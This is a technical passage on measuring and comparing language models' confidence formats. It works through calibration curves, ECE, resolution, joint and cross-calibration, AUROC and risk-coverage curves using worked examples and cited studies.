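| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Sampling agreement often depends more on the dataset than on the word. It is much higher for "possibly" on SciQ (0.86) than for "likely" on SimpleQA (0.57). The human survey median for "likely" (0.70) is 0.13 above sampling agreement on SimpleQA, 0.04 above it on HaluEval and 0.26 below it on SciQ. The combined table's value of 0.655 matches HaluEval almost exactly. A study that used only one of these datasets could therefore report overconfident wording, underconfident wording or close agreement.

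For seven of the 13 models, the average correlation between a word's value on a dataset and the model's accuracy there was above 0.6. Using accuracy as the value, Liu and colleagues had found the same pattern, with an average correlation of 0.76. Some correlation is expected. If a model uses "likely" on most questions, hard or easy, the average for "likely" will mostly reflect how hard the questions are.

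A word's average agreement can also be far from the agreement for an individual answer. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade. PopQA answers described as "uncertain" had an average sampling agreement of 0.35, but this answer had an agreement of 1.00.

### Whether the words keep their order

A word's value could change between tasks while its rank among the other words stays the same. Liu and Cohan measured this by correlating the ranking of the words on one dataset with their ranking on another and averaging over all pairs of datasets. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation was 0.88 when they counted the absence of a hedge as one of the words, which suggests a stable order, but only 0.27 when they left it out.

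| Model | All categories | Hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Over all 13 models, the mean fell from 0.73 to 0.39. Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.3-70B were the only two whose correlation did not fall.

One category can have this much influence because there are often few shared words. Suppose three hedges have the ranks 1, 2 and 3 on one dataset and 2, 3 and 1 on another, which gives a correlation of -0.5. If unhedged answers rank highest on both, adding them as a fourth category raises the correlation to 0.4, even though the hedges are ranked no more consistently. Most models thus distinguish reliably between hedging and not hedging, but much less reliably between different hedges.

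The common hedges may be more consistent across datasets than the average of 0.27 suggests. In the full results for Qwen3-32B, "probably" and "likely" both have higher values than "might" and "possibly" on all eleven datasets except SimpleQA. The low average must therefore come mostly from other hedges. For comparing formats, giving the model a short list of well-separated words is probably safer than letting it choose its own.

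Liu and colleagues reported even less stable rankings a year earlier, with a mean correlation of 0.21 over seven models and a high of 0.37 for Qwen2.5-32B. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier study used different models and datasets and ranked words by accuracy, which is noisier than sampling agreement when a word has only ten answers. But raising the minimum to 100 answers per word did not make the earlier rankings more stable, so small samples are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

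Liu and Cohan told four models that they had excellent awareness of their own confidence. Earlier work had found that this instruction brought models' wording closer to human usage, but here the averages for different confidence words moved closer together in all four models. For Qwen3-32B, their spread fell from 17% of their mean to 12%.

### Training the model to fit the table

Eikema and colleagues trained three open models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, to follow a table that gives each hedge a range of probabilities, rather than fitting a table to the models. To make the training data, they drew ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, measured how well each answer agreed with the others, and added the hedge whose range contained that agreement. An answer with an agreement of 0.6 got "likely", and one with 0.95 got "certain".

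Yona and colleagues' binned metric measures how well a model's decisiveness matches its sampling agreement. On PopQA, OLMo2 13B scored 0.52 with an ordinary prompt, 0.58 with a prompt that asked for hedges and 0.78 after training. The trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions that it had not trained on. The share of right answers fell by between 0.5 and 3.6 percentage points.

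The judge that scored decisiveness used the same table as the training data, so the result shows that the model learned to apply this table to its own sampling agreement. After such training, a fixed human mapping works much better for comparing the model's words with its sampling agreement. The training doesn't make the mapping a more reliable guide to whether the answers are right, because a model that repeats the same wrong answer ten times will learn to call it "certain".

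## Calibration curves, separate and joint

Researchers usually check a format against correctness labels by drawing a calibration curve, which plots accuracy against confidence. Two formats can have identical curves and still give unrelated confidences, so a comparison also needs the accuracy for each combination of the two confidences.

### Drawing a curve for each format

The calibration curves for both formats must use the same questions, answers and correctness labels. For each format, the researcher groups answers of similar confidence and plots one point per group, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal indicate calibrated confidence, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The plot should show the number of answers and an uncertainty interval for each point, because otherwise a point based on ten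 answers looks as reliable as one based on a thousand.

In this invented example, a model gave only four distinct confidence values across 200 questions. The intervals use Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small groups than the simple formula.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 96 | 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.56 to 0.81 |
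| 0.80 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.69 |

The model is clearly overconfident at 0.95 and 0.90. The interval at 0.50 is so wide that the ten answers are compatible with both good calibration and a large error in either direction. ECE is $(120 \times 0.15 + 50 \times 0.20 + 20 \times 0.20 + 10 \times 0.10)/200 = 0.165$, and more than half of it comes from the answers at 0.95.

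Real models can be more extreme. In Dai and Wang's data, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 in 68.4% of its replies and was right in 79% of those, which contributes about $0.684 \times 0.21 = 0.14$ to its ECE of 0.15. GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the questions where it stated 95, and these contribute about 0.04 to its ECE of 0.08.

### Bins for a format with few values

When replies cluster at two or three confidence values, most bins are sparse or empty, and Dai and Wang warn that calibration estimates then become unreliable. The rule for assigning values on a bin's edge also starts to matter. With ten equal-width bins, 0.90 shares a bin with 0.95 if each bin includes its lower edge, but not if each includes its upper edge.

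Merging two groups leaves ECE unchanged if both are overconfident, as in the table. If one is overconfident and the other underconfident, their errors partly cancel. Suppose 48 of the 50 answers at 0.90 were right, making that group underconfident by 0.06. In separate groups, 0.95 and 0.90 would contribute $(18 + 3)/200 = 0.105$ to ECE. In a shared bin, they would contribute $(18 - 3)/200 = 0.075$. Giving each stated value its own group avoids this cancellation. Token confidences rarely repeat, so they still need bins, and bins with equal numbers of answers keep the confidence intervals similar in width.

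A format that fills many bins is also at a disadvantage in small samples. Even with perfect calibration, the accuracy in a group of $n$ answers differs by chance from the confidence $p$, by about $0.8\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ on average. With 200 answers and an accuracy near 0.7, the expected ECE would be about 0.026 for a format that always gives 0.7 and about 0.08 for one that spreads the answers over ten bins of 20. Part of the apparent advantage of a format that uses few bins can therefore be an artifact.

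### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression determines the groups from the data. It fits the non-decreasing curve of accuracy against confidence that has the smallest squared error relative to the correctness labels. The usual algorithm starts with one group per confidence value and merges neighboring groups wherever accuracy drops as confidence rises, until no drops remain.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Isotonic fit |
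|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Here accuracy drops from the 0.60 confidence group to the 0.70 group, so the algorithm merges them and gives both the accuracy $12/20 = 0.60$. The average gap between confidence and accuracy falls from 0.06 to 0.04.

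Isotonic regression needs no bin edges and works for both crowded and continuous formats, but it assumes that higher confidence never goes with lower accuracy. In the earlier example with confidence words, "very likely" answers were right 60% of the time and "likely" ones 80%. Isotonic regression would give both words 70% and hide the reversal, so the plot should also show the raw points. The curve is also unreliable at its ends. If the five answers with the highest token confidence all happen to be right, the curve ends at 1.0. Researchers can estimate uncertainty intervals by resampling the questions many times and refitting both formats' curves on each resample.

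### Identical curves with zero correlation

Suppose two formats each give a confidence of 0.9 or 0.5 on 400 questions, with 100 questions in each of the four combinations.

| | $b = 0.9$ | $b = 0.5$ | Accuracy for $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.9$ | 100 of 100 right | 80 of 100 right | 180/200 = 0.9 |
| $a = 0.5$ | 80 of 100 right | 20 of 100 right | 100/200 = 0.5 |
| Accuracy for $b$ | 180/200 = 0.9 | 100/200 = 0.5 | |

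Both formats are perfectly calibrated, and their curves consist of the same two points on the diagonal. Because the table is symmetric, they also have the same AUROC. The 280 right and 120 wrong answers form 33,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Format $a$ gives the right answer higher confidence in $180 \times 100 = 18{,}000$ pairs and equal confidence in $180 \times 20 + 100 \times 100 = 13{,}600$. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is $(18{,}000 + 6{,}800)/33{,}600 = 0.738$.

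Yet the correlation between the formats is zero, because $b$ is 0.9 on exactly half the questions whether $a$ is 0.9 or 0.5. The two values differ by 0.4 on 200 of the 400 questions.

The same two curves could also come from formats that are identical on every question, with a correlation of 1. The formats can't disagree on every question, because accuracy on the same questions would then have to be both 0.9 and 0.5. Right answers with $a = 0.9$ make up 45% of all questions, and right answers with $b = 0.5$ make up 25%. Both groups include the right answers with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.5$, so the 20-point difference must come from questions where both formats give 0.9. At least a fifth of all questions must therefore get 0.9 from both formats, so the correlation can be anything from -0.2 to 1.

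Seeing both confidences tells a user more than seeing one. Ranking the answers by the accuracy of their cell gives three levels, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. A right answer then ranks above a wrong one in $100 \times 120 + 160 \times 80 = 24{,}800$ pairs, and $160 \times 40 + 20 \times 80 = 8{,}000$ pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half, AUROC rises to $(24{,}800 + 4{,}000)/33{,}600 = 0.857$.

DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, gives a starker example with two calibrated experts who only ever state 1/4 or 3/4. Both state 3/4 with probability 9/16, and both state 1/4 with probability 1/16. They differ with probability 3/16 in each direction. The event always happens when the experts give the same number and never when they differ. Each expert alone is rather imprecise, but together they predict the event perfectly. When both state 1/4, the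 event is certain, although any average of their numbers is 1/4.

### Different curves from the same knowledge

Different calibration curves are equally weak evidence of conflict between two confidence formats. If a model's stated confidence is 0.99 whenever its token confidence is 0.9, and 0.80 whenever its token confidence is 0.5, the two formats rank all questions in the same order, but at most one of them can be calibrated.

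Psychologists have found that people's calibration also depends on the format of the question. Hansson, Juslin and Winman, in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, cite a 1999 study by Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson, among others, for the finding that people's probability judgments are often fairly realistic, while the probability intervals they produce are extremely overconfident. For example, about 80% of the statements someone rates as 80% likely might be true, but their 80% intervals for city populations might contain the true figure far less often.

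Hansson and colleagues explain this by naïve sampling, in which people treat the few cases they remember as representative of the whole population. A proportion in a small random sample is right on average, but a range is usually too narrow. With four remembered cases, the range from the smallest to the largest has only a $3/5$ chance of containing the next case. The same memory can therefore give reasonable probabilities and poor intervals. Language models may have this problem for a different reason, but a difference between two formats' curves doesn't by itself show that the formats draw on different information.

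### Resolution and the 842 matched questions

A calibration curve contains a second kind of information besides its distance from the diagonal, namely how far its points spread vertically. Resolution measures this spread:

$$\text{resolution} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,(\text{acc}_k - \bar y)^2$$

Here $\bar y$ is the overall accuracy. Resolution is zero if accuracy is the same in every group, and it is highest if every group is either all right or all wrong. It is part of the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and the correctness label, for which lower is better:

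$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\text{conf}_k - \text{acc}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \text{resolution} + \bar y(1-\bar y)$$

The equation is exact when all confidences in a group are equal. In the four-cell example, overall accuracy is 0.7, so the last term is 0.21. Each format has a reliability term of 0 and a resolution of $0.2^2 = 0.04$, so its Brier score is 0.17. Using both formats raises resolution to $(0.3^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.5^2)/4 = 0.09$ and lowers the Brier score to 0.12. A format that always gave 0.7 would also be perfectly calibrated, but its resolution would be 0 and its Brier score 0.21.

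Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, argue that calibration should not be used to test expertise, because a forecaster can always make the calibration error arbitrarily small. They recommend the Brier score instead. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition of proper scores to events with more than two outcomes, and shows that both parts correspond to desirable qualities in a forecast, whichever proper score is used.

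The difference matters for the 842 questions on which Ghosh and colleagues could compare all their confidence signals. Stated confidence here means the five labels, and sampling agreement is calculated from ten samples. The figures use ten bins, except in the 15-bin column.

| Format | ECE | ECE, 15 bins | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
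| Hidden-state probe | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had half the ECE of sampling agreement, but also half the resolution. A constant confidence of 0.28, the models' accuracy on these questions, would have had a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence improved on that by 0.031 and sampling agreement by 0.056. Sampling agreement's better resolution thus outweighed its worse calibration, but sampling took roughly ten times as much compute.

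Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low ECE of stated confidence to its closeness to average accuracy. Chance may also have contributed to the gap in ECE between the two formats. With 842 questions, perfect calibration would still give an ECE of about 0.025 for stated confidence if it filled five bins evenly, and about 0.033 for sampling agreement if it filled ten. The bins were surely uneven, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that the measured ECE of 0.033 for stated confidence is mostly noise.

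Differences in difficulty between combinations of model and task can also raise the pooled resolution, just as they raised the pooled correlation to 0.83. If half the questions came from combinations with an accuracy of 0.10 and half from combinations with 0.46, a format that returned only its combination's average accuracy for each question would have a resolution of $0.18^2 = 0.032$, as much as stated confidence had in total. Such differences would raise the resolution of both formats, so the advantage of sampling agreement within a single task could be more than twofold.

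Using the same questions for every format also changed the result. The pre-registered comparison, which used different questions for each format, found ECEs of 0.036 for stated confidence and 0.043 for sampling agreement, with widely overlapping intervals. Ghosh and colleagues had predicted that sampling agreement would be the best calibrated and stated confidence the worst, but neither comparison supports this.

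### Accuracy given both scores

None of these figures reveals whether stated confidence would add anything for a user who already has sampling agreement. That depends on joint calibration, which looks at accuracy for each combination of the two confidences:

$$q(x, y) = P(\text{right} \mid a = x,\ b = y)$$

In the four-cell example, $q(0.9, 0.9) = 1.0$ and $q(0.5, 0.5) = 0.2$. The average gap between $q$ and a format's own confidence is a joint version of ECE. For format $a$ the gaps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, so its joint ECE is 0.2, although its ordinary ECE is zero.

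A researcher can plot this by drawing $a$'s calibration curve twice, once for each value of $b$. When $b$ is 0.9, the curve lies above the diagonal, with accuracy rising from 0.8 at $a = 0.5$ to 1.0 at $a = 0.9$. When $b$ is 0.5, the curve lies below the diagonal, with accuracy rising from 0.2 to 0.8 between the same two values of $a$. If $b$ added no information about accuracy beyond what $a$ provides, the two curves would coincide.

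A full analysis takes four steps:

1. Sort the answers into a two-way table by both confidences, with the count, accuracy and interval for each cell.
2. Test whether accuracy varies with $b$ among answers with the same $a$, and then whether it varies with $a$ among answers with the same $b$.
3. Fit a combined score on some of the questions and measure its gain in Brier score and AUROC on the rest.
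4. Repeat the test with a second reply in format $a$ in place of format $b$.

In the example, a chi-squared test gives 22.2 for the answers with $a = 0.9$ (100 versus 80 correct) and 72 for those with $a = 0.5$ (80 versus 20 correct). The sum, 94.2, is far above the 5% threshold of 5.99 for two comparisons, so $b$ adds information.

The fourth step is needed because averaging noisy replies improves them even within one format, so a second format can add information even if both reflect the same underlying confidence. The gain from a second format is evidence of a different signal only if it is larger than the gain from repeating the same format.

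A low correlation doesn't guarantee added information either. If $b$ is a copy of $a$ with random errors unrelated to the answers, the correlation could be 0.3, but anyone who knows $a$ would learn nothing from $b$.

For formats with many values, a logistic regression replaces the table:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{1 - P(\text{right})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L(a) + \beta_2 L(b), \qquad L(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

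Fitting the regression with and without the last term shows whether $b$ adds information. The improvement is significant at the 5% level if twice the difference in log-likelihood exceeds 3.84. Confidences of exactly 0 or 1 must be replaced with values such as 0.01 and 0.99, because $L$ is infinite at 0 and 1. The regression should also include an indicator for each task and model. Otherwise $b$ may seem to add information only because it is lower on harder tasks.

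The regression needs fewer questions than the table but assumes a smooth relationship. It would miss the pattern in DeGroot's example, where the event happens exactly when the experts agree, unless it included a term for the product of the two scores.

The table needs enough questions in each cell. In the worst case, when accuracy is near 0.5, the requirements are:

| 95% margin for a cell's accuracy | Answers in the cell |
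|---|---|
| ±0.20 | 24 |
| ±0.10 | 96 |
| ±0.05 | 384 |

For an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, each of the two cells needs about 290 answers. The number of questions required grows when answers crowd onto a few values. If each format has three values with shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the formats are unrelated, the rarest cell holds 1% of the questions. Getting 96 answers in that cell would take 9,600 questions. Merging rare values first is usually more practical.

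### When one forecaster makes another redundant

The theory comes from research on weather forecasts. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, compare two people who state a probability of rain each day. Because even a constant forecast can be calibrated, they rank calibrated forecasters by refinement. Forecaster A is at least as refined as B if someone who sees only A's forecasts could add random noise to them and get calibrated forecasts with the same distribution as B's.

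For example, let A state 0.9 or 0.5 equally often and B state 0.8 or 0.6 equally often, both calibrated. When A states 0.9, the imitator states 0.8 with probability 3/4 and 0.6 otherwise. When A states 0.5, the imitator states 0.8 with probability 1/4 and 0.6 otherwise. It then rains on $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 80\%$ of the days with an imitated 0.8 and on 60% of those with an imitated 0.6, just as it does when B states those numbers. A is therefore more refined than B. DeGroot adds that anyone choosing between two forecasts should take the more refined one, whatever decision depends on it. Many pairs of forecasters can't be ranked this way because neither can imitate the other.

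Refinement compares the forecasters one at a time. The two formats in the four-cell example have the same distribution, so each is at least as refined as the other, and yet each adds a great deal to the other. DeGroot and Fienberg prove that A makes B redundant exactly when

$$P(\text{rain} \mid a, b) = P(\text{rain} \mid a)$$

for every pair of forecasts that occurs. Checking this requires the joint table, which two separate calibration curves can't supply.

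DeGroot and Fienberg also warn that the average of two calibrated forecasts may not be calibrated. In the four-cell example, the averages are 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, but the accuracies are 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The average therefore has an ECE of 0.15, while each format alone has an ECE of zero. The average still has a better Brier score than either format (0.15 against 0.17), and it ranks the cells correctly, with an AUROC of 0.857. Refitting the average on graded answers would restore calibration.

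*Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) describes "grouping loss" as the gap between the available information and the information that the calibration uses. If both formats are available, the grouping loss for $a$ alone is the difference between the Brier scores, $0.17 - 0.12 = 0.05$. The loss comes from treating answers with accuracies of 1.0 and 0.8 as one group, and answers with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.2 as another.

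### Cross-calibration

Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, combine calibration and redundancy in one condition. For an event that either happens or doesn't, forecast $a$ is cross-calibrated with respect to $b$ if

$$P(\text{event} \mid a, b) = a$$

A cross-calibrated forecaster makes the best use of the other forecaster's information as well as their own. Cross-calibration implies ordinary calibration but is much stricter, and neither format in the four-cell example is cross-calibrated.

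If $a$ and $b$ are each cross-calibrated with respect to the other, the same probability equals both, so they must be identical wherever they occur together. Two different confidences in the same answers can both be calibrated, but they can't both be cross-calibrated. Joint calibration therefore requires the two confidences to match each other as well as the accuracy, while separate curves only compare each confidence with the accuracy.

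A strict test of the condition needs far more data than most studies have. In a test Feinberg and Stewart proposed in 2008, two forecasters each pick an interval for the probability. The first forecaster passes if the observed frequency falls within their interval for every combination of the two picks. With only five intervals there are 25 combinations. Strähl and Ziegel simulated a first forecaster who always picked the correct interval and who passed in 11% of runs with 10,000 outcomes, 33% with 100,000 and 85% with a million. The failures occurred because rare combinations had too few outcomes to give a reliable frequency.

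Strähl and Ziegel propose regression tests instead. In one simulation, where one forecaster knew less than the other, such a test detected the lack of cross-calibration in 16% of runs with 50 outcomes and 53% with 200. Those outcomes were continuous and so carried more information than a right-or-wrong label, which means a study of language models would probably need more outcomes. They fit their logistic regressions with a penalty that keeps the coefficients finite, which is also useful when every answer in some cell is right.

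### Why large disagreements can improve a score

Two confidences that differ widely can't both be the best estimate of the chance that an answer is right. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) prove that data can be used to identify and correct errors in at least one of them.

Suppose two predictors differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on a share $\alpha$ of all cases. The argument then runs as follows:

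1. Split the disagreements into cases where $a$ is higher and cases where $b$ is higher. One of the two groups holds at least $\alpha/2$ of all cases.
2. In that group, the average of $a$ and the average of $b$ are at least $\varepsilon$ apart.
3. The actual frequency of the event in the group can't be closer than $\varepsilon/2$ to both averages, so at least one predictor is off by $\varepsilon/2$ or more.
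4. Shifting that predictor's values in the group by its average error lowers its Brier score by the group's share times the squared error, which is at least $\alpha\varepsilon^2/8$.

The four-cell example has $\alpha = 0.5$ and differences of 0.4, so the guaranteed gain is about $0.5 \times 0.4^2/8 = 0.01$, but the actual gain is larger. On the 100 questions with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.5$, accuracy is 0.8, so $b$ is too low by 0.3. Raising $b$ to 0.8 on these questions lowers its overall Brier score by $0.25 \times 0.3^2 = 0.0225$, from 0.17 to 0.1475. The same correction works for $a$ on the 100 questions with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.9$.

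After these two corrections, the formats never differ by more than 0.1. Roth and colleagues show that repeating such steps always leads to near-agreement on almost all cases. Each step lowers one predictor's Brier score by at least a fixed amount, and the score can't fall below zero, so the process must end.

The result guarantees that the formats agree, but not that their confidences are correct. In the example, both corrected formats still give 0.5 on the 100 questions where only 20% of answers are right. Because they agree there, the procedure leaves those confidences unchanged. Each format's own calibration also gets worse, since the only answers still given a confidence of 0.5 are from that group. ECE rises from 0 to $0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.075$, even though the Brier score improves. A two-way table would show the error.

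The argument also depends on both scores estimating the same probability, which sampling agreement and stated confidence may not do. The researcher needs new graded answers that were not used to fit either score and that come from the same population as the future questions. Users must accept corrected values that depend on both formats and are no longer what the model reported in either. The theorem doesn't imply that a model's own replies in two formats will converge.

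The number of graded cases needed doesn't depend on how complex the predictors are, but it can still be large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it grows as $1/(\alpha^3\varepsilon^2)$. Limiting differences above 0.1 to at most about a tenth of cases takes on the order of 100,000 graded cases, a hundred times as many as estimating accuracy in a single group containing a tenth of cases. These are worst-case guarantees, and a few hundred questions are enough to detect a large disagreement like the one in the example. For comparisons among many formats, Roth and colleagues describe a way to reuse one graded sample for a very large number of corrections without losing statistical validity.

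Two scores that nearly agree overall can also differ greatly on average within small groups. If they differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on a share $\alpha$ of cases, their averages over a group that makes up a share $m$ of all cases can differ by up to $\alpha/m + \varepsilon$. With $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.05$, this bound is 0.15 for a group containing half of the cases but 0.55 for one containing a tenth. Roth and colleagues suggest extra care, such as a panel of experts, for the individual cases where the scores still disagree, which is practical because there are few of them.

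## AUROC and decisions to answer or abstain

Software that acts on a model's confidence often either shows each answer or withholds it. AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, measures how well a confidence format supports this choice across all thresholds. But two formats can have the same AUROC and lead the software to show different answers.

### Comparing AUROCs on the same answers

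A researcher can compare two formats by computing both AUROCs from the same answers and correctness labels, then computing an interval for their difference. Separate intervals make the difference look less certain than it is, because an unusually easy or hard sample of questions tends to move both AUROCs together. The interval for the difference can come from the paired bootstrap used by Kumaran, which computes both AUROCs on each of 1,000 resamples of the questions and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

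If the two AUROCs have standard errors $s_a$ and $s_b$ and their errors correlate at $r$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2 - 2 r s_a s_b}$$

On 2,000 questions, GPT-4o's stated numbers had an AUROC of 0.606 and its labels had one of 0.587. If roughly 60% of the answers are right, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.013. The 95% interval for the difference of 0.019 is then about -0.016 to 0.054 if the errors in the two AUROCs are uncorrelated, -0.006 to 0.044 if they correlate at 0.5, and 0.008 to 0.030 if they correlate at 0.9. The numbers would be clearly better than the labels only in the last case.

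Researchers can also compute AUROC for a model's decisions to answer or abstain. Because ties count as half, AUROC is the average of the share of right answers that the model gives and the share of wrong answers that it withholds. If a model gives 80% of its right answers and withholds 60% of its wrong ones, AUROC is $(0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.70$. The calculation requires the answers the model would have given when it abstained, so the researcher has to collect the answers first.

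### Equal AUROC with different orders

Suppose two formats both rank every right answer above every wrong one, so each has an AUROC of 1, but the second format reverses the first's order within the right answers and within the wrong answers. The reversal doesn't affect AUROC, which only compares right answers with wrong ones.

Reversing a group of $m$ questions produces squared rank differences that add up to about $m^3/3$. If a share $p$ of $n$ answers is right, the two groups have $pn$ and $(1-p)n$ questions, and in a large sample Spearman's correlation is

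$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6}{n^3}\cdot\frac{(pn)^3 + ((1-p)n)^3}{3} = 1 - 2\bigl(p^3 + (1-p)^3\bigr)$$

This gives $1 - 2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$ at an accuracy of 0.5 and $1 - 2 \times 0.73 = -0.46$ at 0.9. The correlation becomes negative once accuracy passes about 0.79, because most questions then belong to one reversed group. Two perfect error detectors can therefore rank most pairs of questions in opposite orders.

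With lower AUROCs, the formats can differ even more. If a format has an AUROC of 0.5, reversing its ranking of the answers gives another format with an AUROC of 0.5, and the correlation between the two is -1.

The converse can also happen. Let 5% of the answers be wrong, and let the first format rank all of them at the bottom, for an AUROC of 1. The second format keeps the order of everything else but moves the wrong answers to the top, which gives an AUROC of 0. Each right answer moves down by 5% of the ranking and each wrong answer moves up by 95%, so

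$$\rho = 1 - 6\,(0.95 \times 0.05^2 + 0.05 \times 0.95^2) = 1 - 6 \times 0.0475 = 0.715$$

If only 1% of answers are wrong, the same move leaves a correlation of 0.94. When a model is highly accurate, AUROC depends on where a few wrong answers rank, which hardly affects a correlation over all questions. A high rank correlation with a good format is therefore weak evidence that a second format will catch errors.

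### Risk-coverage and accuracy-rejection curves

Selective prediction means answering only when confidence passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. An accuracy-rejection curve shows the same data by plotting accuracy on the answered questions against the share of questions rejected.

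Like AUROC, both curves depend only on the order of the confidences, as *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) points out.

A common summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve, AURC, for which lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives it for $N$ answers without ties, sorted from the highest confidence to the lowest:

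$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{(i)}$$

Here $R_{(i)}$ is the share of wrong answers among the first $i$. An error near the top of the ranking raises almost every term, and it raises the terms with the fewest answers most. With 100 answers, an error in first place adds 0.052 to AURC, one in 50th place adds 0.007, and one in last place adds 0.0001.

AURC can therefore differ between two formats that have the same AUROC. In this invented example, two of five answers are wrong (W) and three are right (R).

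| Format | Order, most confident first | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | W R R R W | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $b$ | R W R W R | 0.50 | 0.35 |

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises AURC for giving too much weight to errors made with high confidence. It proposes plotting the wrong answers shown as a share of all questions, not just of those answered. The area under this generalised curve, AUGRC, follows from AUROC and accuracy:

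$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,p(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2$$

It is 0.20 for both formats in the example. Two formats applied to the same answers have the same $p$, so AUGRC always ranks them in the same order as AUROC. The malware paper still uses a version of AURC because it focuses on the low-coverage region, which AUGRC weights less. In its data, the two metrics ranked the systems similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91. AURC is a reasonable choice when only the most confident answers will be shown. If most answers will be shown, AUROC or the risk at the intended coverage is more relevant.

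### Ties and interpolation

When many answers have the same confidence, a curve has only a few real points, and the area under it depends on how the researcher connects them. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared connecting the points with straight lines (linear interpolation) and with steps. They measured the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), where higher is better. The table shows Qwen3-32B's averages over four classification tasks.

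| Confidence method | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise | Rank, linear to stepwise | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 1 to 5 | 0.573 |
| Stated number | 0.758 | 0.713 | 2 to 4 | 0.661 |
| Number for the likelier of two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 3 to 2 | 0.689 |
| Mean of four stated numbers | 0.741 | 0.734 | 4 to 1 | 0.678 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 | 5 to 3 | 0.623 |

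Sampling agreement fell from first to last in the ranking, while token probability, which has few ties, did not change. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was evaluated without token probabilities, sampling agreement fell from first to fourth of four.

A threshold can only accept or reject a tied group as a whole, which is why steps are correct. Suppose all four samples agree on 80 of 100 answers, of which 64 are right, and three of four agree on the other 20, of which 6 are right. The user has two useful options:

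- answer everything, with an accuracy of 0.70
- reject the 20, with an accuracy of 0.80

By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when everything is rejected. Linear interpolation draws a line from 0.80 up to that point, so the model appears to reach an accuracy of 0.90 when it rejects 60% of the questions, although no threshold achieves this. The linear area is $0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.8 \times 0.90 = 0.87$, but the stepwise area is $0.2 \times 0.70 + 0.8 \times 0.80 = 0.78$. A format without ties and with an area of 0.82 would rank below this one under linear interpolation and above it under stepwise interpolation.

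A user could also reject some of the tied answers at random. In the example, that would raise the area to only 0.79 on average, because a random subset of the top group still has an accuracy of 0.80. Most of the inflation comes from the line leading to the artificial end point.

Sampling agreement has the lowest AUROC of the five methods as well as the lowest stepwise area, which is only slightly above the 0.652 that random confidences achieved. However, the methods used three different prompts, so the models' answers may have differed. The stepwise area rises with accuracy even if the confidence is no more informative, so the smaller differences in the table are hard to interpret.

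Linear interpolation is common. Merdjanovska and colleagues found it in published code that calls a general-purpose area function from the scikit-learn library. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of scientific claims, also uses it for AURC. The choice of interpolation hardly affects the area when a score has many distinct values, so a report should give the number of distinct values along with the area.

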